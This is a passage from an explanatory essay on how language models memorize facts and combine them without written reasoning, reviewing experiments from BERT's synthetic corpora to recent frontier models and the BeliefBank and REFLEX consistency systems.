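Balesni and colleagues avoided shortcuts by teaching existing models new facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented marriages and birthplaces, then asked questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The models could recall each fact separately and usually answered correctly when they wrote out their steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance, even though training had included two-hop questions and answers about other invented people. When both facts appeared in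 the same training document, Llama 3 8B could combine some of the pairs.

The model also had some success combining one new fact with one familiar one. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the language's creator. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions without written steps. The score was limited because the model recalled only about 65% of the familiar facts, compared with more than 99% of the new ones. Balesni and colleagues did not explain the difference between the two experiments, but the later result from Zhang and colleagues suggests a possible reason. In the experiment with familiar facts, the familiar fact was always the second step, and the model may have had practice using it that way during pretraining.

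Newer models do much better on natural facts. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions without written steps, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. The questions joined otherwise unrelated facts, for example by asking which element's atomic number equals the age at which a certain person died. Always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. Gemini's prompts listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the model more computation but no relevant information. Without the numbers, it scored 46% and 18%.

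Gemini's scores come with a caveat because users cannot turn off the model's reasoning. The test supplied the beginning of its answer and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in text the service did not return. However, all the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, which would be surprising if hidden reasoning were common.

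Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than factual questions. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics and coding, without letting the models write out their reasoning (chain of thought, or "CoT") before answering. They measured a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it. The length of the tasks that models could do without written reasoning had been doubling about once a year.

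GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, appears to be a larger improvement. One question asked for a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as a certain grain. To identify the grain, the model had to work from a description of a flag to a country, then to its national drink. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts without written reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded once. Astra's accuracy fell as the chains grew longer. On a question about an element, it dropped from 100% to 20% as the starting point moved from Belgrade back to the city of Einstein's birth. Because there were only 24 handwritten questions, the results are better evidence of what Astra can sometimes do than of how often it succeeds.

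Astra is a looped transformer, which may help it use the result of one lookup in the next, as in the small models of Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence, and we cannot tell the two explanations apart using these questions.

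## Memorization, and tests on models trained on real text

In the rule experiments, BERT stored nearly every training fact, and the only doubt was whether it could infer new ones. Ordinary pretraining text contains far more facts than a model can store, so Kassner, Krojer and Schütze ran a second set of experiments to find out which facts a model retains when its capacity is limited. They cut BERT down to one layer with three attention heads and vectors of 192 numbers instead of 768. They generated new corpora from 125,000 entities, 20 relations and 2,250 attributes. This time they tested the model only on facts it had trained on.

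### How often a fact has to appear

The first corpus had 800,000 random facts in 100 groups of 8,000. Facts in the first group appeared once, those in the second group twice, and so on up to 100 times. BERT recalled almost none of the facts that appeared fewer than 15 times, and about 80% of those that appeared 100 times.

The figure of 15 is specific to this corpus and model. In the next experiment, BERT recalled most facts even though each appeared only once. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) also reports a threshold frequency for learning a fact and relates it to model size by a power law.

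Kassner and colleagues intended the model to be too small for its corpus, but its size may not be the only reason it failed to learn rare facts. Picking one entity out of 125,000 takes about 17 bits, so storing the objects of 800,000 random facts would take about 13.5 million bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the single layer, with under half a million parameters, could hold about 1.6 million bits. But if each entity had its own input vector, those vectors would add 24 million parameters, which would be more than enough at the same rate. The estimate comes from a different kind of model and may not apply here. A fact that appears 100 times also gets 100 times as much training as one that appears once, so the model may also have had too little training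 on the rare facts to learn them.

Schütze's group studied the effect of frequency again five years later in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), using OLMo-7B, a model trained on real text that is publicly available. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the object. The share of facts the model recalled rose almost linearly with the logarithm of that count (a correlation of 0.93). In English, a cutoff of 108 documents correctly predicted whether the model would recall a fact in 82% of cases. English recall reached about 80% after an eighth of the training steps they examined and hardly improved afterwards.

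This is a correlation, and Liu and colleagues note that showing causation would require changing the training text. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) does that by inserting invented facts into the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on questions about those facts rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of exposures doubled.

OLMo recalled some facts even though they were rare in a given language, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of these successes to transfer from English. Many involved relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent, where guessing is easier. But the model's internal states for these queries were more similar to those for the same queries in English than they were for rare facts it got wrong, and guessing alone would not explain that difference.

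More repetition does not always help a model recall facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a Llama model with 1 billion parameters trained on the same documents 100 times. Its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, even though it kept getting better at predicting the text. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models forget some facts while learning others throughout pretraining.

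A model may also answer wrongly because it cannot retrieve a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models had encoded nearly all the facts tested but often failed to recall them. Letting the models reason before answering recovered a substantial share of the facts they had failed to recall. This is less of a concern for the 2020 experiment, because its queries repeated the training facts word for word with only the object hidden.

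### Patterns and exceptions

The second corpus tested schema conformity, or how well a fact fits the pattern of facts about similar entities. The program drew groups of 250 entities and, for about half of the relations, gave each group ten typical attributes. For a group of primates, the typical attributes for "eat" might include bananas and nuts. Each member had a 50% chance of being paired with each typical attribute, so the corpus might state that chimpanzees and baboons eat bananas but omit that gorillas do. The program also added exceptions by pairing members with random attributes.

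When every fact appeared once, BERT recalled all the pattern facts and about 80% of the exceptions. Kassner and colleagues then repeated each exception ten times. BERT now recalled all the exceptions, but its accuracy on pattern facts fell to about 90%. They concluded that the two kinds of fact compete for limited memory, and that frequency influences which kind the model learns better.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) expresses this competition as an inequality:

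capacity for random facts ≤ total capacity − capacity used for structure

The paper argues that structure, meaning regularities such as grammar and logical rules, often takes priority. This fits BERT's perfect score on pattern facts in the first run, but the second run suggests that enough repetition can change the priority.

The competition may be milder in deeper networks. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simple case mathematically. A learner receives examples x, each with a label of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a fixed rule, the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers in x. With probability ε, the label is set by a coin toss, so the learner can only memorize it. The learner is not told which labels are random, and it has to both reproduce those labels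 and apply the rule to new examples.

A learner with enough spare parameters can both learn a rule and memorize labels. The balance between the two depends partly on regularization, a penalty that keeps the learner's weights small. A stronger penalty can help it learn the rule but make it memorize fewer labels. In an experiment with images, Farné and colleagues found that this trade-off was much smaller in deeper networks, which learn their own representations of the input. The conflict may therefore be less severe in larger models than in a one-layer BERT.

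### Does a model need to store every pattern fact?

Kassner and colleagues inferred that a language model need not store every fact that fits a schema. If it has learned from a few examples that birds fly, it can fill in that pigeons fly. In the model used by *The Cost of Compression* (2026), each base fact determines the answers to c queries, so N queries require only N/c independent facts. A language model that can derive answers still has limited memory, but it has fewer facts to store.

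The 2020 experiment does not establish that BERT made this saving, because the researchers report testing it only on facts it had seen. The corpus left out about half of the facts that fit each pattern, so they could also have tested BERT on those, for example by asking it whether gorillas eat fruit.

Even the perfect score is hard to reconcile with the inference. For each entity and relation, the corpus contained about five of the ten typical attributes. A model that had learned only the group's pattern would rank stated and unstated attributes alike. A perfect score would therefore mean that BERT had learned something about each individual entity if the scoring accepted only the stated attributes, but the pattern would have been enough if it accepted all ten. Kassner and colleagues describe the test set as identical to the training set, which suggests the stricter scoring, but they do not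 explain how they handled the missing attributes.

Even if BERT did fill in missing facts, it would be doubtful whether to call this rule use. The rule "birds fly" can be applied to an animal known only to be a bird. The schema corpus, unlike the enriched composition corpus, had no relation that marked the members of a group, so BERT could recognize them only by the attributes they shared. Filling in the gorilla's diet because gorillas otherwise resemble chimpanzees is better described as pattern completion. This goes beyond recall, but BERT could have inferred Kevin's fever from his other symptoms in the same way.

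Later work on training supports the idea that models learn general patterns before individual facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies. The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was. Their accuracy then stalled before they began to link particular people to particular attributes, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people to learn. The researchers traced this delay to attention, because the models had to learn to attend to the person's name. When some people appeared more often than others, the delay was shorter, but the models then took longer to learn about the rarer people. Frequent facts can therefore help a model learn to retrieve facts in general, although they also compete with rare ones.

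Filling in also causes errors. As soon as Zucchet and colleagues' models learned about individuals, they began to make overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports a related error in pretrained models, where more common knowledge displaces less common knowledge and produces false answers. Models could make this error with exceptions, for example by predicting that a flightless bird can fly.

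Limited memory may encourage generalization. Morris and colleagues found that models memorized until they reached capacity and only then began to generalize, memorizing less about individual examples. But by their estimate, BERT-base had enough capacity to memorize the 2020 rule corpora many times over, and it still generalized on several one-hop rules. Reaching capacity therefore does not seem necessary for every kind of generalization.

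### Testing BERT and RoBERTa

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze also checked whether models trained on ordinary text had learned symmetry and inversion. They queried the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa in both directions, for example asking for Indonesia's capital and then for the country whose capital is Jakarta. For size comparisons, they hid the comparison word and checked whether the model preferred "larger" or "smaller". They counted a pair of answers as consistent if the answers obeyed the rule, whether or not they were true. For each relation, they reported the more consistent model.

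| Relation | Consistent | Consistent and correct | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares borders with | 152 | 152 | 2 |
| Capital of / has capital | 59 | 59 | 1 |
| Is the opposite of | 179 | 170 | 71 |
| Larger / smaller (countries) | 54 | 23 | 99 |
| Larger / smaller (planets) | 9 | 9 | 36 |

The models may have memorized both versions of facts about borders and capitals, so their results on these facts are weaker evidence that they learned the rules than they appear. Both versions are common on the web. The researchers found 54,800 Google hits for "jakarta is the capital of indonesia" and 1,290 for "indonesia's capital is jakarta". They designed the invented facts to avoid this problem.

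To test the results on opposites further, the researchers replaced "is the opposite of" with "is the same as" and got many of the same answers, including "high is the same as low" and "low is the same as high". The models had evidently learned to associate "high" with "low", perhaps from phrases that put opposites side by side, such as "good cop, bad cop". This association works in both directions, so it produces consistent answers without the model having learned that "opposite" is a symmetric relation. The researchers do not report how many answers stayed the same, so the test casts doubt on the 179 consistent pairs but does not show how many of them the association explains.

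The models did worst on size comparisons. Kassner and colleagues suggest that the models had less to memorize here, because Wikipedia articles name a country's capital and neighbours but rarely list the countries smaller than it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because choosing randomly between the two words would produce consistent pairs half the time, and the models' pairs were consistent only 35% of the time for countries and 20% for planets. The models often chose the same word in both directions, predicting that the sun is bigger than the earth and that the earth is bigger than the sun. This could reflect a preference for one word, but it resembles BERT's treatment of every relation as symmetric in the synthetic experiment.

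### Adding consistency from outside

Kassner and Schütze next worked with researchers at the Allen Institute for AI on making a model's answers agree with each other. They built a system around the model without changing its weights. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) stored a model's yes-or-no answers in a symbolic memory and called them beliefs, meaning only that the model had given those answers. A constraint solver then checked the stored answers for conflicts and changed some of them.

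Suppose the model answers that a poodle is a dog, with confidence 0.9, and that a poodle has no tail, with confidence 0.4. A constraint with weight 0.8 requires dogs to have tails. Keeping both answers breaks the constraint and adds a penalty of 0.8. Changing the first answer adds a penalty of 0.9, and changing the second adds 0.4. The solver chooses the lowest penalty, so it changes the second answer to say that a poodle has a tail. In the real system, the solver weighs thousands of answers and constraints together. A second mechanism places relevant stored answers before new questions. The model wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but corrected its answer when the question included a reminder that swallows are not fish.

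The researchers tested the system on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. With both the solver and the reminders, consistency, the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfied, rose from 72.5% to 97.0%. Accuracy, measured by the F1 score, rose from 69.3% to 86.6%. Most of the gain came from the solver, which reached 96.0% consistency and 85.8% accuracy without the reminders.

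These gains depended on 2,612 constraints, which the researchers drew largely from an existing database of common knowledge, partly by hand. They also used the constraints to work out many of the correct answers for the test, so the solver and the answer key relied on the same assumptions. The solver still made errors, such as concluding that a rat was a cat because rats, like cats, have tails and, according to the model's answers, catch mice.

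REFLEX, the successor system, did not need constraints written in advance. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had a model with 11 billion parameters generate reasons for each possible answer, then reasons for those reasons. They asked it whether each statement was true and each inference valid, and ran the solver on the resulting network. In one case the model answered that heating ice melts it, that melting leaves a puddle, and that these two statements imply that heating ice leaves a puddle, but it also answered that heating ice does not leave a puddle. The solver reversed that last answer.

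| Test set | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency improved by 8 to 11 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. Answers can be consistent with each other and still be false, and REFLEX had to use rules from the same model whose errors it was meant to correct. When the researchers examined 50 of its mistakes, about 30% involved a missing rule and about 30% a false belief that the solver had failed to correct. Neither system changed the model itself, which would give its old answers again if asked without the solver.

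Kassner reviewed this work in the dissertation she submitted in September 2024 and defended in August 2025. She wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made significant progress on the failures she had studied but had not fully solved inconsistency or missing knowledge. She described their contradictions as subtler than the obvious ones of earlier models, and cited studies that still found errors with negation and logical rules. She also considered the knowledge and reasoning in a model's weights insufficient on their own, and saw written reasoning and the retrieval of outside documents as practical ways to compensate. Those models are now old, but a 2026 test by Yoon and colleagues found the same weakness with negation in much newer ones.
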